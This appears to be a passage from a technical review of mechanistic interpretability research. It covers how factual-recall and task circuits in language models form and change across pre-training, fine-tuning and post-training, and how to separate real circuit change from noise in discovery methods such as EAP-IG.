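If the extraction circuit works for everyone, the model could learn it from a few people who appear often and then use it for the rest. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the i-th person appear with probability proportional to i^(−α). Everyone appears equally often when α is 0, but the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth when α is 0.7.

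The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. A more uneven distribution lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people. Unevenness also slows learning after the plateau, because the model is slow to learn about people who appear rarely, and they make up most of the population. The best distribution therefore depends on how much of the training run the plateau takes up.

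Zucchet and colleagues got better results by changing the distribution of people during training. The model first saw only a subset of the people, which shortened the plateau, and then saw everyone equally often. When there were many people to learn about, the model learned more this way than with any fixed distribution they tried. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from a dataset in which every sentence has the same purpose. Natural text requires many circuits at once, and a schedule that helps one may hinder another.

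### Attention heads and MLP layers in a real pre-training run

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed factual recall in OLMo-7B, an open model trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens. They used 40 checkpoints at regular intervals from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, plus the finished model. They tested 160 facts of ten types, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*.

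The model took roughly 100 billion tokens to reach 80% accuracy on facts about locations, and roughly 290 billion to reach it on facts about people's names. By about 290 billion tokens, the right name was usually among its ten most probable answers, so its remaining errors were mostly in ranking. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names take longer because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places.

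Patching every component at 40 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute. The researchers instead used information flow routes, a method that starts at the output and works back through the layers, keeping only components whose contribution exceeds a threshold. They then sorted the components by how widely they contributed. A general attention head contributes across many token positions, a relation-answer head contributes to the answers for one type of fact, and an answer-specific head contributes only to the answer for one fact.

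The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024:

| Type of head | At 20 billion tokens | At the latest point counted |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |

General heads therefore appeared first, and most specialised heads appeared later. Heads in layers 10–18 kept their roles more often than heads in early and late layers. Answer-specific heads changed the most. The set of these heads in the finished model had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 with the set at the checkpoint before it. If the two sets were the same size, they would share a third of their heads.

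The two checkpoints behind that figure seem to be almost 2 trillion tokens apart, because the regular series stops at 838 billion, so the figure doesn't show how quickly the heads were changing. A head's label can also depend on a single fact, so a small change in the head's contribution may be enough to add or remove the label. The result does show that the final set of answer-specific heads was not yet in place at 838 billion tokens. It doesn't show that the model had stopped needing the old ones, since the method involves no ablation.

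The MLP layers looked much steadier. Most remained general throughout, although many shifted to relation-answer roles around the time accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues advise caution because they used a threshold of 0.9 for MLP layers and 0.1 for heads, and because each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so a whole layer is likely to contribute to almost everything. A layer could replace many of its stored facts and still count as general.

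### Knowledge circuits when a model learns new facts

Ou and colleagues studied continual pre-training, in which a finished base model is trained further to predict ordinary text that contains new information. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, which have between 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 10 million tokens of biographies of 50,000 people. A fifth were real celebrities with invented attributes, and the rest were fictional. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times. Training lasted from 7 epochs for Phi-1.5 to 25 for GPT-2 Small.

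At successive checkpoints, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit for recalling a person's city, major or employer. EAP-IG scores an edge by taking the difference between the sending node's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts and multiplying it by an average gradient, here taken at five points between the two prompts. They kept enough of the highest-scoring edges to reach over 70% of the full model's performance. For GPT-2 Small, that meant 8,000 edges, about a quarter of the total. The 70% threshold is much looser than Hanna and colleagues' standard, and many of the 8,000 edges may matter very little.

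Ou and colleagues measured how concentrated the importance was within a circuit. They converted the scores into shares P(e) that add up to 1 and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

Four equally important edges have an entropy of 1.39. If one edge has 97% of the importance and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. In all four models, entropy fell quickly at first and more slowly after a turning point. This came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models. Similarity to the final circuit also rose more slowly after that point. Ou and colleagues call the period before the turning point "formation" and the period after it "optimisation".

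An experiment with fixed edges is better evidence for dividing training into two phases than the entropy curve, because many quantities change quickly at first and then slow down. Ou and colleagues took the set of edges from one checkpoint of GPT-2 Small and tested it with the weights of every other checkpoint. During formation, the choice of edges made no difference. During optimisation, sets of edges from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than sets from before it. The edges chosen during formation therefore mattered for later performance, even though they brought no immediate benefit.

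During formation, the number of mover heads rose from almost none and the number of relation heads fell, mostly in the middle and later layers. Both then levelled off while recall kept improving. Ou and colleagues conclude that the later layers first learn to extract attributes and the earlier layers then build richer representations of each person. Zucchet and colleagues found the same order in a model trained from scratch.

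A pre-trained GPT-2 model can already recall some facts, so it is surprising that it would need to develop mover heads. The way heads are classified may partly explain this. A head counts as a mover head if the subject's tokens affect the output through that head at least ten times as much as the relation's tokens do. Before the model is trained on an invented person, that person's name carries no attribute to extract, so a head that already moves attributes for real people might not qualify. Testing the same heads on facts the base model could already recall would show whether they are new or were already moving attributes.

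Circuits found using rare facts and circuits found using common facts worked about equally well on common facts, but the circuits found using common facts did poorly on rare ones. Ou and colleagues infer that a model recalls rare facts badly because its representations of them are weak, not because it lacks a suitable circuit. The models also learned new attributes of celebrities more easily than attributes of fictional people.

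One difficulty with these results is that similarity to the final circuit will usually rise towards the end of a run, simply because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights. Another is that Ou and colleagues smoothed their performance curves over three epochs, which would hide swings between epochs like those in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*

### What new facts do to old ones

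Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned their pre-trained model on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model learned the new facts after much longer fine-tuning. Including some of the original biographies in the fine-tuning data partly restored the lost knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop.

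The model starts fine-tuning with overconfident, wrong predictions about people it has never seen, which is part of the problem. It began making these predictions as soon as it had learned facts about the people in its training data. It has to unlearn those predictions before it can learn the correct ones, and the updates damage other facts in the meantime. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this damage.

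The damage could have come from the extraction circuit or from the stored facts. Attention patterns changed very little during fine-tuning, which counts against the extraction circuit as the source. Zucchet and colleagues then trained a small MLP without attention to store pairs of items, and new pairs disrupted old ones in much the same way. They conclude that changes in the MLP layers' key-value memories are the main cause. This evidence is indirect. A stronger test would put the original MLP layers back into the fine-tuned model and check whether the old facts return. If the conclusion is right, the model still looks up the old facts in the same way but finds the wrong content. A comparison of which nodes and edges belong to the circuit could miss this change.

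When Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of new biographies for 10 epochs, more than 60% of the edges in its knowledge circuits changed. This is compatible with stable attention patterns, because an edge's score depends on what the sending node writes as well as on where heads attend. Changes in the MLP layers can therefore move edges in or out of the top 8,000 even if every head attends to the same tokens as before.

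Mixing in earlier training examples reduced the forgetting. Ou and colleagues take this as a sign that the old circuit components could still be reactivated, but those examples contain the old facts, so the model may have relearned them instead.

### Whether post-training moves knowledge

Post-training usually aims to change how a model responds, not to teach it thousands of new facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-training changes where factual information affects the answer. They compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two kinds of models trained from them, finished assistants and models that had only been through SFT. The two post-trained Llama models come from different developers, so they aren't successive stages of one training run.

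Du and colleagues used a version of causal tracing that adds no noise. They paired a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a false one that had a different subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to label the statement true or false. They ran the model on the false statement, replaced the residual stream at one layer and one token with its value from the true statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map the effect in each model.

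The maps hardly changed. Across seven sets of statements, the Llama base model's map had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.998 with the assistant's, and the range was almost the same for the base and SFT models. One of the seven sets came from the SFT data, so the result also holds for facts used in fine-tuning. Mistral gave similar results, except on one set of negated Spanish translations, where the SFT model performed so badly that its map had no clear meaning.

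These correlations may make the models look more alike than they are. Du and colleagues divided each map's range into 20 equal intervals and set everything in the lower half to zero, which removes small differences. The test also guarantees some agreement. The two statements are identical before the subject, so patching those positions can't change anything in any model, and the vector at the last token of the final layer always determines the answer. The correlation between two separately pre-trained models, such as Llama and Mistral, would be a useful baseline. If it were also close to 0.98, the high correlations would be little evidence about the effects of post-training.

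Swapping activations between models is more informative because it tests what the activations contain. Those from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, while those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones. But it isn't clear that the additions concern facts, because the task was to judge statements and post-training may have changed how the model represents the judgement.

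They found a similar contrast between truthfulness and refusal. The difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements gives a direction that can classify new statements. On all six test sets, the Llama base model's direction classified the assistant's activations with an accuracy within four percentage points of that of the assistant's own direction. Refusal changed much more. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction from the assistant left them at 95%. The stable factual results therefore don't mean that post-training changed little inside the model.

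These results also don't conflict with the forgetting that Zucchet and colleagues observed. A map averaged over many statements shows which layers and tokens matter for the facts a model can still judge, so it could stay the same even if the model lost a fair number of individual facts. When a model fails on most of the statements, as Mistral's SFT model did on the negated translations, the method can no longer locate the knowledge.

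## Task circuits followed through pre-training, and how to tell change from noise

The heads in a circuit can change while the model keeps doing the task equally well. In OLMoE, for instance, some of the strongest early induction heads later stopped acting as induction heads. So if a circuit looks different after fine-tuning, fine-tuning may not be the reason. To help judge whether it is, researchers can compare the difference with how much the same circuit changes during ordinary pre-training, and with how much two circuits extracted from the same checkpoint differ.

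### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four simple tasks through the pre-training of the Pythia models. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. Eleven come from the first 512 steps, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000. One step covers 2.1 million tokens, so the whole run covers about 300 billion. The researchers tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from those with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

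| Task | Example | Preferred answer | Change in the corrupted prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | The Mary-and-John sentence | "Mary" over "John" | Mary gives the drink | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | A woman's name | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | An ending above 32 | The first year ends in 01 | 200 |
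| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | "key" in place of "keys" | 200 |

All but the smallest model ended with about the same performance, and once a model had learned a task, it rarely got much worse at it. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks sooner. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion had learning curves more like the 160-million-parameter model's.

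The timing of individual head types may explain this limit. Name mover heads appeared after 2–8 billion tokens in models of all sizes, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Most models' induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the same time. If a task needs a type of head that forms no faster in a large model, extra size won't make the model learn the task sooner. This evidence is only about timing. Tigges and colleagues didn't test the explanation by delaying or speeding up the formation of any head.

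### The heads change, but the algorithm stays

In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. The model's performance hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small may be involved, but they do not establish the mechanism.

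To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they needed to describe it without naming particular heads. They first studied the fully trained 160-million-parameter model and found that it does IOI in much the same three steps as GPT-2 small. Induction heads (and, in the larger models, duplicate-token heads) detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads keep the name-mover heads from attending to it, and the name-mover heads copy the other name to the output.

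Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared, also take part in the last step. They work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. By the time they act in Pythia, both names have high scores, and the heads lower the repeated name's score more.

The researchers then classified the heads separately at each checkpoint. A head counted as a name mover if, given a name, it put that name among its five highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases. A head counted as an S-inhibition head if removing its positional signal reduced the name movers' attention to the right name, increased their attention to the repeated name and lowered the model's preference for the right name. Induction and duplicate-token heads only needed an above-average score on the usual test.

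Finally, they used path patching to measure how much of each step these heads account for. For the S-inhibition heads, this share is their effect through the name movers divided by the effect of all earlier heads through the name movers. For example, if the S-inhibition heads change the logit difference by 1.5 and all earlier heads together change it by 2.5, the share is 60%. If the model switched to an algorithm that uses other types of head, unclassified heads would account for more of the total and the S-inhibition heads' share would fall.

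The shares stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed, and none shifted sharply when individual heads changed roles. They were above 70% for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50% for the other two steps. Tigges and colleagues measured them at every later checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model and at about a third of the checkpoints of the larger ones.

This is good evidence that the algorithm for IOI stayed the same at the level of head types and the order in which they act, but weaker evidence about the details. With a share of 50%, another mechanism could still contribute substantially, and many heads will have an above-average induction score. The S-inhibition heads could also change how they encode their signal without changing the shares. The researchers ran this test only on IOI. For the other three tasks, they compared the circuits' nodes and edges, which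 isn't enough to tell whether the algorithm is the same.

This result makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning has built a new circuit. If one name mover head replaces another during fine-tuning, a head with no earlier role in the task becomes necessary, and the old circuit may stop being faithful. The circuit is new by those criteria, even though the model still finds the answer in the same way. To test whether the algorithm is also new, researchers need to check what the new heads do and where they get their input.

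### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

Exact patching takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out. Testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 70 prompts would take about 4.5 million runs for one checkpoint. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) instead estimates the importance of all edges together:

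1. Run the model on a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, and save every node's output in both runs.
2. Make m mixtures of the two prompts' token vectors, z and z′. Hanna and colleagues recommend m = 5, which gives mixtures that lie 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one.
3. Run the model on each mixture and compute the gradient of the performance measure L with respect to each node's input. The gradient gives the change in L per unit of a very small change in that input.
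4. Average the gradients over the mixtures and multiply the result by the difference between the sending node's two saved outputs.
5. Average the scores over all prompts and keep the edges whose scores are furthest from zero.

For an edge from node u to node v, the score on one pair of prompts is

score(u → v) = (a_u(x′) − a_u(x)) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂i_v

where a_u is the output of u, i_v is the input of v, and the sum runs over k = 0, 1, …, m − 1. The formula uses the gradient at v's input because that input is a sum of earlier nodes' outputs. Replacing what u contributes along this edge therefore changes v's input by exactly a_u(x′) − a_u(x).

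The original method, edge attribution patching (EAP), used only the gradient at the clean prompt, which can give the wrong score. For example, suppose L equals an activation a when a is below 1, and stays at 1 when a is higher. The clean prompt gives a = 3 and the corrupted prompt gives a = 0. Patching would lower L from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero. EAP-IG averages the gradients at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The first two are 1 and the others are 0, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. This is much closer than zero to the true effect of −1.

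To decide how many of the ranked edges belonged in the circuit, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, using at most 5% of all edges. The circuit's size can therefore differ between checkpoints.

### What Jaccard similarity measures

The usual way to compare two circuits is Jaccard similarity, the number of nodes or edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

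J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. It can look low even when two circuits are fairly alike. If the circuits are the same size, the fraction of edges they share is 2J/(1 + J), so a similarity of 0.5 means that two-thirds of each circuit's edges are also in the other.

Differences in size also lower the score. If a circuit grows from 100 edges to 200 and keeps all the original edges, the similarity between the two versions is only 0.5. This matters for the Pythia results because some circuits changed size considerably during training, with no clear pattern across models or tasks.

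Tigges and colleagues found that the nodes in a circuit kept changing between checkpoints while the circuit slowly became more similar to the final one. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable, but the gendered-pronoun circuit sometimes changed a lot even late in training. Similarity to the final circuit changed more smoothly when they compared edges using Jaccard similarity weighted by each edge's importance. This suggests that many of the changes between checkpoints involve components of little importance.

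High overlap can also be misleading. In Hanna and colleagues' work on faithfulness, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the known IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding greater-than circuit reached only 51%. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuit probably performed badly because it lacked one crucial edge, from the token vectors to the first MLP layer.

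### An invented example of a noise baseline

Suppose a researcher extracts a 100-edge circuit from each of two checkpoints, using a fresh sample of prompts each time. The circuits share 80 edges. Together they contain 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 distinct edges, so their Jaccard similarity is 80/120, or about 0.67. Training may have replaced a fifth of the circuit, but the change of prompts could also explain some or all of the difference.

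Now suppose the researcher extracts two circuits from the same checkpoint, again with different prompts, and their similarity is 0.70, which means they share about 82 of their 100 edges. Changing the prompts alone therefore changed about 18 edges. The comparison between checkpoints found 20 changed edges, so almost none of that difference is due to training. With only one pair of runs, even the remaining two edges could be chance.

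When EAP-IG is run on the same prompts at both checkpoints, any difference between the circuits must come from the weights, because identical weights would give identical circuits. But the difference may be trivial. If the circuit keeps the top 100 edges, for example, the 100th and 101st can have almost equal scores, and a tiny change in the weights is enough to swap them. Resampling the prompts shows how many edges are this close to the cut-off.

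The Pythia study measures how similar circuits are across checkpoints, but doesn't compare this with how similar they are when extracted repeatedly from a single checkpoint. Many of the node swaps it found at every checkpoint could therefore be noise from the extraction. The heads that gained or lost a role in the 160-million-parameter model are stronger evidence of real change, because separate tests of what each head does showed the same gains and losses over long stretches of training.

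### How noisy circuit discovery is

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. An edge's importance varies between pairs of prompts. Researchers usually want its average over all prompts of a certain kind, but must estimate it from a limited sample. Approximate methods such as EAP-IG add their own errors. Researchers then use the continuous scores to decide whether to keep or drop each edge, so small errors can produce visibly different circuits.

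They tested this on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. To measure sampling noise, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, then repeated the whole search on each dataset and compared the circuits. In further tests, they paraphrased the prompts, changed how they corrupted them, and used the median of the edge scores instead of the mean.

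Nearly all of these changes produced very different circuits. Even when Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI instead of approximating the effects, an edge's importance varied a lot between prompts from the same distribution. A more accurate version of EAP-IG would therefore remove only part of the noise. When they varied several choices at once on greater-than in GPT-2 small, no method consistently gave more stable circuits than the others.

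*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) is somewhat more optimistic. It proposes CEAP, another way of scoring edges, and tests it on the same three tasks in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. When the prompts were resampled, CEAP's circuits varied no more than EAP-IG's, and often less, with comparable faithfulness. The paper also found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. Mixing templates can therefore make a circuit look unstable when the model is using several circuits consistently. A researcher who changes the mix of templates between two checkpoints could also mistake the resulting difference for an effect of training.

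Tigges and colleagues followed circuits in both Pythia models in that test, which have 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and their tasks included all three used in the test. The problem therefore applies directly to their setting, although the amount of noise will depend on the prompts and circuit size.

### Differences between training runs

Even a perfectly measured circuit might be particular to one training run. The random seed determines a model's initial weights and, usually, the order of its training data, so training the same way with another seed gives a different model. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so it is usually unknown whether the circuit would appear with another seed. They cite evidence that even high-level findings can depend on the seed. Near the point where an ability emerges, chance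 differences between runs can produce distinct groups of models that differ in how they generalise and in their internal mechanisms.

Jaccard similarity is a poor tool for comparing circuits across pre-training seeds because the heads within a layer have no natural order. Swapping heads 3 and 7, with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. If head 3 is a name mover in one run and head 7 is a name mover in another, the two circuits may work identically but show no overlap when compared by head number. Researchers have to match heads by function first, or compare the steps of the algorithm as Tigges and colleagues did. They found that the IOI algorithm was broadly similar in models with different numbers of heads and layers, which gives some reassurance, but all these models belong to one family and were trained on the same data.

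Fine-tuning makes the comparison easier because two runs that start from the same base model also start with the same head 3 and head 7, so the labels usually keep their meaning. A researcher can fine-tune the model twice with the training examples in a different order and use the similarity between the two circuits as a baseline. If the two circuits differ from each other as much as each differs from the base model's circuit, the task probably didn't require those particular edges to change. This would be a useful check on comparisons of arithmetic circuits before and after fine-tuning.

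### Reuse and necessity in OLMo-2-1B

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures how consistent circuits are across prompts within a single checkpoint. It uses EAP-IG to score attention heads and whole MLP layers for each prompt, and keeps the highest-scoring components, for example the top 10%, as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consists of the components that appear in at least a given percentage of these per-prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a per-prompt circuit that belongs to the task circuit. If each per-prompt circuit has 20 components and an average of 15 are in the task circuit, reuse is 75%.

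Necessity measures how much more damage the removal of the task circuit does than the removal of randomly chosen components:

necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after circuit removal) / accuracy of the intact model

The random set has the same number of heads and MLP layers as the task circuit. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% after random removal and to 30% after circuit removal, the circuit's necessity is (60 − 30)/90, or 33%.

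In five finished models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, the median reuse was 88.6% when a component had to appear in at least half of the per-prompt circuits. The circuits were stable in this sense but not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers, and in the Gemma-2 models, the circuits for IOI and for evaluating logical expressions were identical.

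Circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. Relevance patching, a related method that computes the gradients differently, produced circuits with an average similarity of only 0.23 to EAP-IG's circuits for the same task. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56. A similarity of 0.56 between circuits from two checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence that the model has kept a circuit for a particular task.

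The researchers also measured reuse and necessity at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Eight came from the main stage of pre-training, and the other two came after anneals, which are final stages that use about 51 billion tokens of curated data while the learning rate falls. An anneal is still pre-training, but like fine-tuning, it is short and uses more carefully selected data.

For these checkpoints, a component had to appear in at least 95% of the per-prompt circuits to count as part of the task circuit. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse was 19–26% on IOI, 7–19% on addition, and 15% or less on the other four tasks.

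The model performed near chance on addition, science questions and the multiple-choice task about colours for most of the main stage, including the period when reuse was high, so this pattern doesn't mean that it had good circuits early and lost them. Early in training, a model may process all prompts in much the same way, which would give high reuse even if it couldn't do the task. Reuse would then fall as the model learned to distinguish between prompts. Reuse alone can't separate this from a real change in a task's circuit.

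The anneals brought large changes in a short time. Accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on the easier science questions, and from 38% to 98% on the colour task. Reuse rose to 30–33% on the colour task but fell to 7% on IOI. The necessity of the IOI circuit, here drawn from the top 30% of components, was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, but only 9–13% after the anneals.

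The fall in IOI necessity is striking because an anneal contains little more than 1% as many tokens as the main stage. The annealed models may have spread the task over more components or developed backups. But necessity also falls if removing random components does more damage than before, even if the circuit matters just as much. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components, and removing a few at random already lowers its accuracy a lot. Running the main-stage IOI circuit inside the annealed models would help show whether they still use it.

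### Controls for comparing checkpoints

For a comparison of a circuit before and after fine-tuning, a reasonable set of controls would be:

- **Repeated extraction.** Resample the prompts many times at each checkpoint, keeping the same mix of templates, and compare similarities within a checkpoint with those between checkpoints. Méloux and colleagues recommend that circuit studies routinely report such stability measures.
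- **Equal sizes and a chance level.** Compare circuits with the same number of components and calculate how much overlap to expect by chance. If two circuits each contain a randomly chosen 30% of a model's components, their expected similarity is already about 0.18. For circuits with 1% of the edges, it is close to zero.
- **A sufficient ability at both checkpoints.** Tigges and colleagues regard circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, as generally not meaningful, and the same caution applies to a base model that fails at the task.
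- **Exchanged circuits.** Test the edges from each checkpoint with the weights of the other, as Ou and colleagues did for factual recall. If the old edges are still faithful in the new model, a low Jaccard similarity may only mean that several sets of edges work.
- **Other tasks and random components.** Check that the circuits for one task at two checkpoints are more alike than the circuits for two different tasks, and that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random set of the same size and makeup.
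- **A second method.** Repeat the main comparison with another way of scoring components, since the amount of change might depend on the method.
- **A control run.** Fine-tune the same base model on unrelated text for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate. If the circuit changes as much in this run, the change probably has little to do with learning the task.

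## Entity tracking: fine-tuning on a task the model can already do

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits comes from entity tracking, the task of keeping track of what a text has said about several things. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found that models fine-tuned on arithmetic were better at this task than their base model, and examined the circuit to find out why. They used two of the controls described above, running the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned models and comparing it with random circuits.

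### Seven boxes and four models

Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, starting with something like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q". It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The box letters are random, nothing moves between boxes, and guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box, but the last sentence names the box first, so the model can't find the answer just by continuing a repeated phrase.

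The base model is Llama-7B, and the other three models are fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that chatbot users shared, Goat-7B on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic data without LoRA. None of the three was trained on the box task itself.

Prakash and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from Llama-7B's output. They kept all MLP layers and selected 90 attention heads, counting a head once for each token position where it acts. After they dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, 72 remained, in four groups:

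1. Five Structure Readers act at the first mention of the box in question, the "F" in the list, and collect information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty Position Detectors act at the second "F" and read what the Structure Readers wrote. They encode where in the list the right object is.
3. Seven Position Transmitters copy this position to the last token.
4. Forty Value Fetchers, also at the last token, use the position to attend to the object and copy it to the output.

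To find out what information each group of heads passes on, the researchers patched in activations from a second prompt with different objects and letters. If the original prompt asks about the first box and the second prompt asks about the third box, patching heads that encode position should make the model name the third object in the original prompt. Patching heads that encode the object itself should make it name an object from the second prompt. Most Position Detectors and Transmitters produced the first result, and the Value Fetchers produced the second. The Structure Readers produced neither, so their name describes only where they attend.

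The Position Transmitters seem to encode more than a place in the list. In follow-up tests with slightly altered prompts, patching these heads produced the predicted object at most 38% of the time, and only 16% of the time when the altered prompt named the box before the object.

### The base circuit inside the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

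| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of base circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Faithfulness here is simply the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's. Random circuits of the same size scored 0–1%.

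This is good evidence that the old circuit survived. In the arithmetic models, it even outperformed the whole base model. But a faithfulness of 0.89 is little evidence of where the improvement came from. Goat-7B gained 16 percentage points over Llama-7B, and the old circuit accounts for 7 of them. In FLoat-7B, it accounts for 6. The rest depends on other heads. Vicuna-7B hardly improved, so its high faithfulness score shows only that the circuit was preserved.

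When the researchers searched from scratch for circuits in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each. In both cases, 54 of the 72 base heads reappeared in the same group, far more than would be expected by chance. For example, Goat-7B's 68 Value Fetchers included 27 of the base model's 40, whereas 68 heads chosen at random from the model's 1,024 would include about three. The additional heads had the same roles as the old ones.

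Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit. The difference in circuit size is weak evidence for this, because path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include. They started with the top 200 heads in the arithmetic models but only the top 90 in Llama-7B. If they had also started with 200 in Llama-7B, they might have found many of the same heads.

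Another of their results suggests that it would. When they disabled the heads in Llama-7B that were outside Goat-7B's circuit, without changing any weights, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the disabled heads push the model away from the right answer. If so, Llama-7B could already track entities better than its accuracy suggested, and fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing this effect.

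The circuits are also incomplete. Llama-7B's accuracy fell to 19% without its Value Fetchers, but the arithmetic models Goat-7B and FLoat-7B still reached 41% and 51% without theirs. These two models must have other heads that can fetch the object, perhaps as backups.

### Cross-model activation patching

To find which step of the circuit had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP). Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. CMAP uses two models and one prompt, so any difference between the activations comes from training:

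1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the base model compute the answer as usual.
4. Repeat this over many prompts and measure how much of the gain has moved to the base model.

If B is the base model's accuracy, T is the fine-tuned model's and P is the patched model's, the patch transfers (P − B)/(T − B) of the gain from fine-tuning. For example, if the base model scores 66%, the fine-tuned model 82% and the patched model 78%, the patch transfers 12 of the 16 points, or 75%.

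The two models need the same architecture, so that each head has a counterpart. The base model's later layers must also be able to use the fine-tuned activations. A shared starting point makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. In Du and colleagues' experiments on factual statements, activations from post-trained models often failed when patched into the base model. A patch can therefore fail because the encoding changed, even if the component is important.

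In the box task, activations from the arithmetic models were compatible with Llama-7B. Patching in the Value Fetchers' activations raised Llama-7B's performance to the level of the arithmetic models, and patching in the Position Transmitters' activations gave a substantial part of that gain. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the model's information about position and its representation of the object it fetches.

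The Value Fetcher result is less informative than it looks, because these heads come at the end of the circuit. If fine-tuning had built a new way of locating the object, the Value Fetchers could still have passed on its result, and patching them would have transferred the whole performance gain. The Position Transmitters are better evidence of reuse, since Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers had to be able to use the position they received.

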